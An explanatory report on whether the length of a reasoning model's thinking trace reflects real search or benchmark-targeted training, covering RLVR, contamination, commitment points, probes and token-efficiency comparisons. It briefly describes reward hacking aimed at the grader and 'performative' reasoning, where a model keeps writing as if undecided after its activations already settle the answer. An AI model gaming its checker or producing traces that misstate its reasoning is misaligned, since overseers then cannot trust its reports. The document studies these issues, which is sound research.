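# Whether the Length of a Reasoning Model's Thinking Trace Signals Capability or Benchmark Overfitting

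## Two readings of a long thinking trace

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning, called a thinking trace, before it gives an answer. The trace can run from a few lines to many pages. OpenAI announced the first well-known reasoning model in September 2024, and such models are now a standard product of the large AI companies. The companies and their critics have both treated the length of the trace as evidence about the model, but they have drawn opposite conclusions.

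Suppose two reasoning models get the same score on the same mathematics test, but one writes a thinking trace five times as long as the other's. The model with the longer trace may be searching more thoroughly, trying approaches and dropping the ones that fail. Or training may have made it write at length without improving its answers. The shorter trace is also ambiguous, because the model may have used a quick method or may have been trained on the test questions.

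### How a reasoning model gets to an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often a whole short word but sometimes only part of a longer one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model selects each token based on the question and everything it has written so far. It continues until it writes a special token that ends the text or reaches its token limit. Trace length is the number of tokens in the trace. Each token requires another pass through the network and then becomes part of the input, so a model that writes more gets more computation and somewhere to keep intermediate results. That alone makes it reasonable to expect longer traces to give better answers.

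*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) includes an example from DeepSeek-R1, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model is given a primary-school problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber, and is asked how many bolts the robe takes in total. It restates the problem, halves 2 to get 1, and adds to get 3. Then it writes "Wait" and repeats the sum. It checks whether "half that much" could mean half of something else, rejects that reading, repeats nearly the same check, and finally answers 3.

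Ordinary language models also write out steps if a user asks for them. Reasoning models differ in their training, which usually includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem (16, in DeepSeek's case). The program scores each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce text like that in the correct attempts. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the reward depends only on the final answer and the format of the response, so the trace itself is not rewarded.

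Most of the disagreement about trace length arises because RLVR gives the same reward whether a trace led to the correct answer or merely came before it. If careful search leads to more correct answers, RLVR will make careful search more common. But if a model happens to write three unnecessary rechecks in attempts that were going to succeed anyway, RLVR can reinforce the rechecks too.

### Benchmarks and scores

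A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed method of marking, used to compare models. Two benchmarks, AIME and MATH-500, come up often in this literature. AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students, and each exam has 15 problems with whole-number answers. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems, most of them easier than AIME's.

The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a problem is correct, averaged over the benchmark. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Quite different models can have the same pass@1. A model that solves every problem on a test one time in five has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@8 of about 83%. A model that solves a fifth of the problems every time and the rest never also has a pass@1 of 20%, but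 its pass@8 is still 20%. Liu and colleagues use pass@8 to judge whether a model is ready for reinforcement learning, because the algorithm has nothing to reward if the model never reaches a correct answer.

### How length came to stand for thinking

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the model o1 on 12 September 2024 with two plots of its AIME accuracy. One showed accuracy rising with the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with what OpenAI called "time spent thinking", meaning the computation o1 used while answering. OpenAI's explanation was that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and change approach when the current one was failing. In a post the same day, reproduced in *o1: Smarter than we think* (2024), Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that o1 thought for seconds and that the company wanted later versions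 to think for hours, days or weeks. OpenAI hid the traces and showed users a summary, so outsiders had very little evidence against which to check its claim about long thinking.

DeepSeek changed that in January 2025, when it released R1 with its traces open to anyone. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also described a preliminary model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples. During training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its average response grew longer, though nobody had told it to write more. In the caption to the length curve, DeepSeek interprets this growth as the model learning to solve problems "with more thinking time".

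The paper's most famous example is an "aha moment" in R1-Zero's work on a math problem. The task is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. R1-Zero squares both sides twice and gets a fourth-degree equation. The trace then breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait." and labels this an aha moment. The researchers wrote that it was an aha moment for them too. Textbooks have reprinted the passage, including *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

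After the "aha" in the passage DeepSeek printed, R1-Zero starts over and squares both sides just as before, and the text ends before it reaches an answer. A better method is to write y for √(a + x), so that x² = a − y and y² = a + x. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives y² − x² = x + y, so y = x + 1, which leaves an ordinary quadratic. The passage doesn't show whether R1-Zero ever found this method or any other. It is good evidence that reinforcement learning made the model write the words of a person changing their mind, but weaker evidence that the model changed its approach.

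*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) takes this objection further. It argues that a person who says "aha" is reporting a change that has already happened inside them, while a model that has just written "aha" differs from the model one step earlier only in having one more token in its input. That seems right, but the extra token affects everything the model writes next, so "wait" could set off a useful second attempt even if it doesn't report an internal change.

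### Three things called overfitting

The rival explanation of a good score is benchmark overfitting, which means the model scores higher on the benchmark than it would on new problems of the same kind and difficulty. People use "overfitting" for three things that affect traces differently.

One form of benchmark overfitting is memorising test questions. Benchmarks circulate on the web, where developers gather training data, so test questions end up in that data, a problem called contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that this happened to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with MATH-500 and other popular mathematics tests. Many studies of reinforcement learning had used Qwen2.5, so the claim raises doubts about their results too. A model that has memorised an answer doesn't need to work it out, so its trace could be short.

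Training can also fit a model's habits to a type of test even if no test questions leak. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) that benchmarks are easy targets for RLVR because they are inherently checkable, and that teams at the labs inevitably build training problems very similar to them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also distinguishes training on the test from training on the very narrow thing that the test covers in *On Kimi K3* (2026). This report calls such practices benchmark-targeted training. Epoch AI, a research group, pointed to a related problem in 2025, which is that benchmarks lean towards closed questions with easily checked answers, where reasoning models do best.

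Such habits are not always overfitting in the strict sense. A model drilled on AIME-style problems may do just as well on next year's AIME, in which case its score is an accurate measure of its ability on AIME problems. But we can't infer from that score that the model is good at mathematics in general. The habits could make the thinking trace longer or shorter, depending on what the drilling rewarded.

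The remaining sense is reasoning aimed at the grader, where the model works on what will be accepted as correct and neglects the problem itself. This is a form of reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure. DeepSeek used fixed rules to score R1-Zero's answers in training, and avoided neural reward models, which are networks that judge answers, because it worried about reward hacking. Rules leave less room for it, but a model can still spend tokens on which form of answer the checker accepts or what the question-setter probably had in mind. This makes the trace longer, and at a glance it can look like deliberation.

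### Four explanations of a trace's length

Either ability or training history can produce a long trace or a short one, which gives four cases. Most of the examples below use a problem from MATH-500: in how many ways can 8 people sit around a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together, counting rotations as the same seating? The quick method is to treat the three friends as one block. The resulting six units can be arranged around the table in 5! = 120 ways, and the friends can swap places within the block in 3! = 6 ways, giving 120 × 6 = 720 seatings.

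| | Length comes from ability | Length comes from training history |
|---|---|---|
| Long trace | **Real search.** The model counts the seatings by one method, then by a different one, and compares the results. | **Trained habit.** The model finds that the robe takes 3 bolts and keeps rechecking the same reading of the question. |
| Short trace | **Efficient skill.** The model sees that the block method applies, multiplies 120 by 6 and stops. | **Recall.** The model has met this question in its training data and writes 720. |

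OpenAI and DeepSeek are the best-known proponents of the view that long traces reflect real search. The essay *o1 a technical primer* says that reinforcement learning made o1 better at an implicit search in the text of the trace. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, claims that long traces trained with RLVR have probably sped up progress in general AI capabilities. If that is true, it would be hard to explain the length of the traces by habit alone.

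Kambhampati and colleagues are the main critics of treating trace length as a measure of effort. They observe that the field has celebrated longer traces as a sign of learning to reason and shorter ones as a sign of learning to reason efficiently, which suggests that neither verdict depended much on length. Liu and colleagues point to a bias in GRPO, the RLVR algorithm that DeepSeek used, as a cause of longer traces. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) argues that length tracks a problem's distance from the training data more than its difficulty.

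Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* supports the efficient-skill reading of short traces, since it treats using few tokens relative to the solution as a merit in itself. *Reasoning or Memorization?* supports the recall reading. The natural way to distinguish the two is to test the model on a fresh variant, meaning a new problem with the same structure and difficulty but a different answer. With nine people to seat instead of eight, the block method gives 6! × 3! = 4,320, so a model that only remembers the eight-person answer of 720 will fail.

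One trace can have more than one of the causes described in the cells. When DeepSeek-R1 worked on the seating problem, it reached 720 by the block method, then fixed Pierre's seat, counted again and got 240. Getting different answers from two methods is a good reason to keep going. The 240 covers only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. He could also be on either end, and 3 × 240 = 720. But in the trace that Marjanović and colleagues print, the model doesn't resolve the conflict that way. Many cycles later it gets 240 again, and after that 480. Its search had turned at least partly into repetition, a pattern the researchers call rumination.

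A fivefold difference in trace length between two models may also only mean that they ran at different settings, a possibility to rule out before using the table. Many current models have a thinking budget, a limit or setting that controls how many tokens they may use on the trace. By Raschka's count, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, from July 2026, came with five or six effort settings for each model size. Moonshot ran all its published benchmarks for Kimi K3, a model that Mowshowitz says uses a lot of tokens, at maximum effort.

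### The parts of a trace

A trace can contain both search and habit, so its total length is a crude measure, and researchers have started to divide traces into parts. A candidate answer is a complete answer that appears in the trace before the final one. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) divides the trace at the first candidate answer. The exploration phase is everything up to that answer, and the checking phase is everything after it, where the model checks, refines or replaces it. The commitment point is the earliest point after which the answer the model would give no longer changes.

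In the robe problem, the exploration phase ends when the model first writes that the total is 3, and the checking phase begins with "Wait". The commitment point is harder to place because the text may not mark it. The model might have been set to answer 3 several sentences before it wrote the number. Finding out requires interrupting the trace at successive points and making the model answer immediately, as Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*.

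## How a trace is divided into exploring, checking and committing

Researchers locate the phases of a thinking trace by searching its text for answers, by cutting it short and making the model answer, or by reading the model's activations. These methods measure different things and can place the end of exploration at different points in the same trace.

### Finding answers in the text

Kang and colleagues divide a trace using only its text. They number its lines and give it, along with the problem, to a second language model. That model must identify the quantity the problem asks for and list every line that gives a value for it, right or wrong. A line also counts if only a trivial step remains. For example, if the problem asks for m + n where the result has the form m√n, a line ending in 36√2 counts as the answer 38. The first line on the list ends the exploration phase.

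The analysis covered eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, with 3,427 traces per model. Depending on the model, 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens came after the first candidate answer, and this checking phase raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. In more than 90% of the steps from one candidate answer to the next, the model either repeated a wrong answer or kept a right one.

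The gain is small partly because some benchmarks leave little room for improvement. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, got 92.2% of its first answers and 97.4% of its final answers right, so checking removed two thirds of its errors. On AIME 2024, its accuracy rose from 81.7% to 82.1%. Some of the MATH-500 improvement could be measurement error, though. Human annotators accepted 94% of the extracted answers, and if the second model mistakes an intermediate number for the first answer, the method records an error that the reasoning model never made.

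Kang and colleagues also conclude that models check more on easy problems, which is true of checking's share of the trace but not of the number of tokens spent on it. Checking took up 48% of Qwen3-8B's tokens on MATH-500, the easier benchmark, and 26% on AIME 2024. But all eight models spent fewer checking tokens on MATH-500 than on either year's AIME. The share rises on easier problems because exploration shrinks faster than checking does. Mistral's Magistral Small is an extreme case. Its exploration averaged 12,539 tokens on AIME 2024 and 3,547 on MATH-500, while its checking fell only from 6,424 to 5,936. Checking that responded to difficulty would probably vary more, so Magistral's looks largely like a trained habit.

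A training experiment in the same paper complicates this. The researchers cut correct traces with many candidate answers after the first, second and so on up to the sixth answer, then trained two ordinary language models on each set, using the same total number of tokens. Training on traces with six candidate answers gave scores about 4 points higher than training on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and checking for 0.3, although the checking phase grew by 5,636 tokens per trace. Two models that had gone through reinforcement learning showed the same pattern, gaining 7.7 and 4.6 points on first answers and almost nothing from checking. So a long checking phase can accompany a real improvement in ability without causing it.

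The text shows when a model writes an answer, but the model may have been able to give one much earlier. The method may also mark the answer too early, because it counts a tentative "So the answer is 5?" as a candidate.

### Cutting the trace short

A more direct way to find out what a model would answer partway through its trace is to make it answer at that point. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, let a model finish its trace and then cut the trace at each tenth of its length. They feed each partial trace back to the model with the question and a marker that ends the thinking. The model must then answer with a single letter, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each option.

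Five open models were tested on two multiple-choice benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with about 12,000 questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the models scored between 30.8% and 42.3% with no trace and between 49.0% and 73.1% with the whole trace.

Extra text could help a model by giving it more computation, so the researchers also tested substitutes of the same length. Across both benchmarks, the real traces raised accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 points. Random tokens changed it by −3.9 to +4.2 points, and a trace from a different question changed it by −18.4 to +3.0. The model's own tokens in shuffled order raised it by 0.3 to 10.8. For these models and benchmarks, most of the benefit came from the trace's content about the question. This is good evidence against the idea that length alone explains the gains, though it doesn't show that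 the models needed every part of the trace.

Forcing the model to stop and answer can produce misleading results. Qwen3-8B often wrote a formatting command for boxing its answer, which biased the forced answer towards the letter A, and its measured accuracy fell between the 90% cut and the end. This formatting problem could be mistaken for a late change of answer. The protocol also depends on multiple-choice questions, and cutting the trace only at every tenth can miss changes between cuts.

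Scalena and colleagues avoid the last two problems by cutting the trace after every sentence and accepting open-ended answers. They place the commitment point at the sentence that produces the largest jump in the model's confidence. In traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, that jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. Google's gemma-4 often reached the commitment point after 13% to 23% of the trace, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The benchmarks were the same, so the gap must come from the models, and training is a likely source.

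The researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces to check that the text after the commitment point mattered less. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before that point, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. When they changed half of the later numbers, the answer stayed the same in 72% of runs, so the text after commitment still had some influence.

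A model can also commit early to a wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) looks at wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In 33.8% of its errors, the model had settled on the wrong option by the middle of its reasoning.

### Reading the answer from activations

Activations are the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next, and a probe is a small classifier trained to read information from them. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from partial traces to predict which option the model would finally choose, whether or not it was correct. For an updated DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, an older and easier exam than MMLU-Pro, a probe that combined information across many tokens predicted the model's choice 88% of the time. A probe that used a single token did so 32% of the time, barely better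 than the 28% for a probe trained on random labels.

They compared the probe with forced answers and with a monitor, a separate language model that reads the trace so far and reports which option, if any, it supports. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor needed much more of the trace. The researchers call reasoning performative when the model keeps writing as if the question were open, although its activations already predict the answer. In one MMLU trace, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident before the reasoning began. R1 then went through the four options three times and chose the one the probe had predicted.

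The researchers measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose along the trace. A value near zero means they rose together. R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests it was working out the harder GPQA-Diamond questions as it wrote. The contrast was weaker for OpenAI's larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored 0.435 and 0.227. Boppana and colleagues attribute the difference between benchmarks to difficulty, whereas Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. Both could be true, since the two groups tested different models and benchmarks.

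*Reasoning Theater* also gives evidence on whether words like "Wait" reflect real uncertainty. The monitor marked the points where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. In MMLU traces where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, there were 0.020 of these per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. They were therefore about twice as common when the model was less settled, which is a weaker result than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts.

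The timing is even less clear. R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's prediction on MMLU but not on GPQA-Diamond, and for gpt-oss-120b they seemed to come before the shifts. The results also changed with the size of the window the researchers searched. A trace full of "Wait" is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but the position of a given "Wait" doesn't show when the model changed its answer.

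Another weakness of probes is that a model may not use the information they find. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied addition in versions of Olmo 3, an open model. Probes could read the carried digits from its activations. But when Dalton tried to swap one carry for another, the model gave the sum that the swap should have produced in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), removing the component of the activations that pointed to the answer had more effect, changing whether the model was right in up to 55% of cases. That suggests the answer signal can matter, though deleting information is a less precise test than replacing it and getting the predicted result.

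### One trace, three commitment points

Suppose a model writes a 10,000-token trace on the nine-person version of the seating problem, with the options 720, 1,440, 4,320 (the correct answer) and 40,320. The readings below are invented, but the methods could produce them.

| Tokens written | What the text contains | Forced answer | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A restatement of the problem | 720 | 720 |
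| 2,000 | Some smaller cases | 720 | 4,320 |
| 3,000 | The idea of treating the friends as a block | 4,320 | 4,320 |
| 4,000 | A second approach, fixing one friend's seat | 1,440 | 4,320 |
| 5,000 | A return to the block method | 4,320 | 4,320 |
| 7,000 | First candidate answer, 4,320 (at token 6,200) | 4,320 | 4,320 |
| 8,000 | A switch to 1,440 (at 7,100) and back to 4,320 (at 7,800) | 4,320 | 4,320 |
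| 10,000 | The final answer, 4,320 | 4,320 | 4,320 |

In the text, the exploration phase ends at token 6,200, and the stated answer changes for the last time at token 7,800. The forced answers stay the same from the cut at 5,000 onwards. Suppose the prediction from the probe, which can run at every token, settles on 4,320 at token 1,500. The share of the trace after commitment is then 22% by the stated answer, 50% by the forced answers or 85% by the probe. Researchers could therefore present the same trace as a long search or as mostly a performance after the answer was settled.

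The forced answers fit the definition of a commitment point best, because the definition concerns the answer the model would give if stopped. But the commitment point they give depends on how far apart the cuts are. Between tokens 7,100 and 7,800, the model's latest count is 1,440, which includes only the seatings with one particular friend in the middle. A cut at 7,500 might well produce 1,440, which would move the commitment point to 7,800.

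The probe and the forced answer at token 4,000 measure different things, so their results don't conflict. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates the chance that an answer given now is correct from the chance that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. At token 4,000 the first could be close to zero and the second close to one. A probe trained on final answers predicts the final answer, but even when that prediction is good, the model might reach 4,320 reliably only by writing the remaining steps.

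### The route between answers

A single boundary also hides the route the model took. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs that route with a tool called TRACE. A second language model splits each trace into sub-thoughts, passages that each reach an answer. It then labels how each sub-thought relates to those before it, for example as a verification, a correction or a return to an earlier path. TRACE draws a graph with one node for each distinct answer and an arrow for each move between them, then combines the graphs from similar questions and drops the rare nodes and arrows.

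Among traces with at least three distinct answers, Zhang and colleagues found two patterns. In the Explorer pattern, the correct answer may appear at almost any node, and the model keeps trying alternatives after finding it. In the Late Landing pattern, the early answers are mostly wrong, the correct one tends to come last, and the model then verifies it repeatedly. Qwen3-235B, the largest model they analysed, was an Explorer. Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces were Late Landers.

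Each model generally kept the same pattern across different kinds of question, which suggests that the pattern depends more on how the model was built and trained than on what a problem requires. This consistency doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. The patterns are also averages over many traces, so they don't show that any particular trace explored too much.

The researchers also define a convergence point, after which one more sub-thought improves accuracy by less than a chosen threshold. On a set of date-arithmetic problems, this point came after the eighth sub-thought for both Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-235B was less accurate with its full traces than when stopped there. Finding the convergence point requires the correct answers and a whole set of problems, so it differs from the commitment point of a single trace.

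Correct and wrong traces also differ in where they backtrack. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, scored every line of 6,000 Qwen3-8B traces on AIME problems for how strongly it retracted or redid earlier work. On the 2024 problems, with a moderate threshold for what counts as a backtrack, correct traces typically first backtracked after about 2,000 words and wrong ones after about 3,000. In the last twentieth of the trace, about 4% to 5% of the lines in correct traces were backtracks, compared with 21% to 25% in wrong ones. Wrong traces also had more backtracks close together.

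Wrong traces are longer, so comparing traces at the same relative position removes the simplest effect of length. It doesn't control for difficulty, because hard problems produce more of the wrong traces. Still, the result is a reason to treat an early correction as a normal part of search and a late cluster of reversals as a sign that the search isn't converging.

### Measures meant to replace the token count

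*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the deep-thinking ratio as a better measure of effort than the number of tokens. The ratio is the share of tokens for which the network's prediction settles only in its last layers.

A language model normally uses its final layer's output to assign a probability to every possible next token. Chen and colleagues do the same with the output of every earlier layer to get a provisional prediction at each depth. They compare each provisional prediction p with the final one q using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. A token's settling depth is the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. The token counts as deep-thinking if that layer is at least 85% of the way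 through the network, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer network. If 200 of a trace's 1,000 tokens settle that late, its ratio of deep-thinking tokens to all tokens is 0.2.

Function words such as "and" tend to settle early, while the result after an equals sign tends to settle late. Across eight model settings and four benchmarks, the ratio's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.687, compared with −0.594 for token count, and was negative in only 2 of the 32 combinations.

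Those correlations are less impressive than they look. Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five groups by their ratio and correlated the group averages. A correlation across only five points must exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% significance test. Agreement across most of the 32 combinations is better evidence than any single correlation. But a simpler measure of the model's confidence in its tokens had an average correlation of 0.605, so the advantage over existing measures is modest. The trend also flattened when the researchers lowered the divergence threshold to 0.25.

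It is also unclear whether the ratio measures effort. In one example, the answer "13" settled in earlier layers once the model had written it. A long checking phase that repeats the same answer could therefore lower the ratio, so the ratio would partly measure repetition. Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to pick the better half of 48 responses before a majority vote on AIME 2025. Computing it from the first 50 tokens worked as well as using the whole response (94.7% and 94.0% accuracy). Fifty tokens can't contain much of a search that runs to thousands, but they may show whether the model has started well.

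Other measures follow the activations over time, and trace length directly distorts them. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, treat the activations at successive tokens as points on a path. They define directness as the straight-line distance from the first point to the last, divided by the length of the path between them. A longer path is usually less direct even if nothing else about it changes. In a random walk of N equal steps, the distance from the start grows roughly as √N, so directness falls roughly as 1/√N, from about 0.1 after 100 steps to about 0.01 after 10,000. Harder problems produce longer traces, so their traces will seem to wander more.

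Gjølbye and colleagues correct for this by fitting directness to the logarithm of trace length, separately for each model, and keeping only the part that length doesn't predict. They then correlate it with problem difficulty, which they estimate from the results of 32 models. On competitive programming problems, the median correlation for six reasoning models went from −0.73 before the correction to +0.41 after it. Once length is accounted for, harder problems seem to make the path wander less, not more.

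Ordinary models matched to the reasoning models had a corrected correlation of −0.04 on the same problems, so the training seems to have changed more than trace length there. The difference was smaller in mathematics (+0.05 against −0.11) and almost absent on logic puzzles (+0.26 against +0.24). The researchers caution that the corrected figures don't directly measure the quality of reasoning. A more direct path on hard programming problems could come from a better method or a familiar template.

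### Skill and recall look alike

Any early commitment could likewise reflect either ability or contamination. Boppana and colleagues found that probes could read the answers to MMLU questions earlier in the larger members of the R1 family, and they suggest that larger models store more knowledge in their weights. On a test of knowledge, that counts as ability unless the stored knowledge includes the test's own answers, which would be contamination. The probe would give the same reading in both cases.

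Scalena and colleagues excluded traces where the model already answered correctly without thinking. That makes sense for studying how a trace changes an answer, but it removes many of the cases where skill and recall are hardest to tell apart. In the invented seating trace, the model's first forced answer was 720, which is the answer to the eight-person problem. The model might have remembered that result or miscounted quickly. If it had memorised the nine-person version or seen the block method at once, all three methods could have found 4,320 at the start of the trace.

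## How trace length varies across models, problems and attempts

Researchers compare trace lengths between models, between problems, and between attempts at the same problem, with different results. Harder problems tend to get longer traces, but longer traces are also wrong more often, and a better model may write more, less, or about as much as a weaker one. These findings are compatible, but using one comparison to explain another can lead to mistakes, such as concluding from the high error rate of long traces that thinking longer makes a model worse.

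### Different models on the same problems

OpenAI released two small reasoning models, o1-mini in September 2024 and o3-mini in January 2025. Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, tested both on the 4,428 olympiad-level problems in the Omni-MATH benchmark. OpenAI hid the traces, so the researchers measured their length by token counts. o1-mini solved between 40% and 60% of the problems in each of six branches of mathematics, and o3-mini at medium effort solved more than 50% in all six. On the problems that each model solved, the distributions of trace length were almost identical, so o3-mini was more accurate without using longer traces.

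Raising o3-mini from medium to high effort more than doubled the tokens and added about 4 percentage points of accuracy. The model used more tokens even on problems it could already solve at medium effort.

These results don't explain why o3-mini was better than o1-mini. OpenAI may have improved the model's general ability or trained it on more olympiad-style problems. Omni-MATH is public, and the existing check for leaked questions covered o1-mini but not o3-mini. Ballon and colleagues assume that the overlap for o3-mini is small. If o3-mini had been recalling leaked answers, its traces should have been shorter than o1-mini's. They weren't, which is weak evidence against recall. But extra training on similar problems would fit the data as well as a broader improvement would.

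Newer models differ much more in length. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks commercial models, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 at maximum effort on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task, while Fable 5.1 used 78,000.

The two models tied on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis' index, one with traces a third as long as the other's, but the tie depended on the choice of tests. On the revised version 5, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives Astra 57, while Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* puts the Anthropic model at 50 or below. Models with equal averages on one set of benchmarks can still be good at different things.

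High-scoring models also vary in how much they write. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first with a score of 65 and reports that it generated 275 million tokens over the whole index, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. Astra scored 57 with 54.3 million tokens, fewer than the median. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) looks at the models that no rival outscores without using more tokens. All of them are OpenAI's except Fable 5.2. Long output alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is near the top of the ranking.

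Within one model, the link between effort and score is tighter. Across Fable 5.1's five effort settings, the score rose from 38 at the lowest to 43, 47 and 50, then dipped to 49 at the highest. OpenAI made the same kind of comparison when it introduced o1. Such a comparison shows that a given model can do better with more computation, but it doesn't establish the broader claim people often take from it, that a model with longer traces is better than one with shorter traces.

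These counts are also a rough substitute for trace length. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* reports the average number of output tokens per task, which includes answers, code and commands as well as the trace. Many of the tasks need a long series of actions. On GDPval-AA, a test of realistic office work, Astra took 24 turns per task and Fable 5.1 took 60, so some of Astra's brevity could come from doing fewer things rather than thinking less about each. That brevity may have hurt its performance, since its rating on the test was about 45 points lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which took 45 turns. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so the size of a token varies a little between them.

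### Harder problems and wrong answers

On Omni-MATH, longer traces were more likely to end in a wrong answer. Ballon and colleagues calculated the error rate among all traces above a given length. For o1-mini, the rate was about 50% almost whatever the minimum length. For o3-mini, it reached 50% only among traces longer than about 12,000 tokens at medium effort, or 30,000 at high effort.

A pattern like this can appear even if length has no effect on accuracy. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two problems, and all its traces for a given problem are equally long.

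| Problem | Trace length | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,000 tokens | 9 | 1 |
| Hard | 10,000 tokens | 1 | 9 |

The ten correct traces average (9 × 2,000 + 1 × 10,000) / 10 = 2,800 tokens, and the ten wrong ones average (1 × 2,000 + 9 × 10,000) / 10 = 9,200. Wrong traces are more than three times as long overall only because the average combines the two problems. Within each problem, correct and wrong traces are the same length. Stopping the model at 3,000 tokens would not correct its failures on the hard problem, and would probably make its one successful attempt there fail too.

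Ballon and colleagues tried to remove this effect with a regression that controlled for the branch of mathematics and four tiers of difficulty. Each additional 1,000 tokens was still associated with a fall in accuracy of 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 at high effort. Some of this fall is probably still due to difficulty, because each tier holds more than a thousand of the 4,428 problems on average, and the easy and hard problems in the table could both belong to the same one. Difficulty could also distort any attempt to predict success from features of a trace, such as its early wording, if the analysis doesn't control for it.

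Longer traces can account for most of the gentler slope at high effort, so the slope isn't evidence that the model used its tokens better. If every trace doubles in length and nothing else changes, the same difference in accuracy is spread over twice as many tokens, and the slope halves. Half of 1.96 is 0.98, which is close to 0.81. Ballon and colleagues also attribute most of the change to longer traces. Trace length can't explain the difference between o1-mini and o3-mini at medium effort, because their traces were about equally long.

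Length might still cause some errors itself. Ballon and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning has more chances to go wrong. If each 1,000 tokens carried a 2% risk of a mistake that the model never corrected, a 20,000-token trace would avoid such mistakes only 67% of the time (0.98^20). They also suggest that models reason longer on problems they can't solve. A model that stops soon after it finds an answer it accepts will have short traces when it succeeds early and long ones when it has to keep looking, so long traces can accompany failure without causing it.

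### The same puzzle, solved and failed

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) separates the effect of the problem from the effect of the attempt, and compares models with people. It uses data from de Varda and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that reasoning models tend to produce longer traces on problems that take people longer.

The main test uses H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles with 4,091 human attempts. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Wang ranked the puzzles by how long people took and by the length of each model's traces, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For five reasoning models the correlation was between 0.16 and 0.30, so their traces tended to be longer on puzzles that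 took people longer, but only weakly. For DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model without a thinking trace, it was −0.05.

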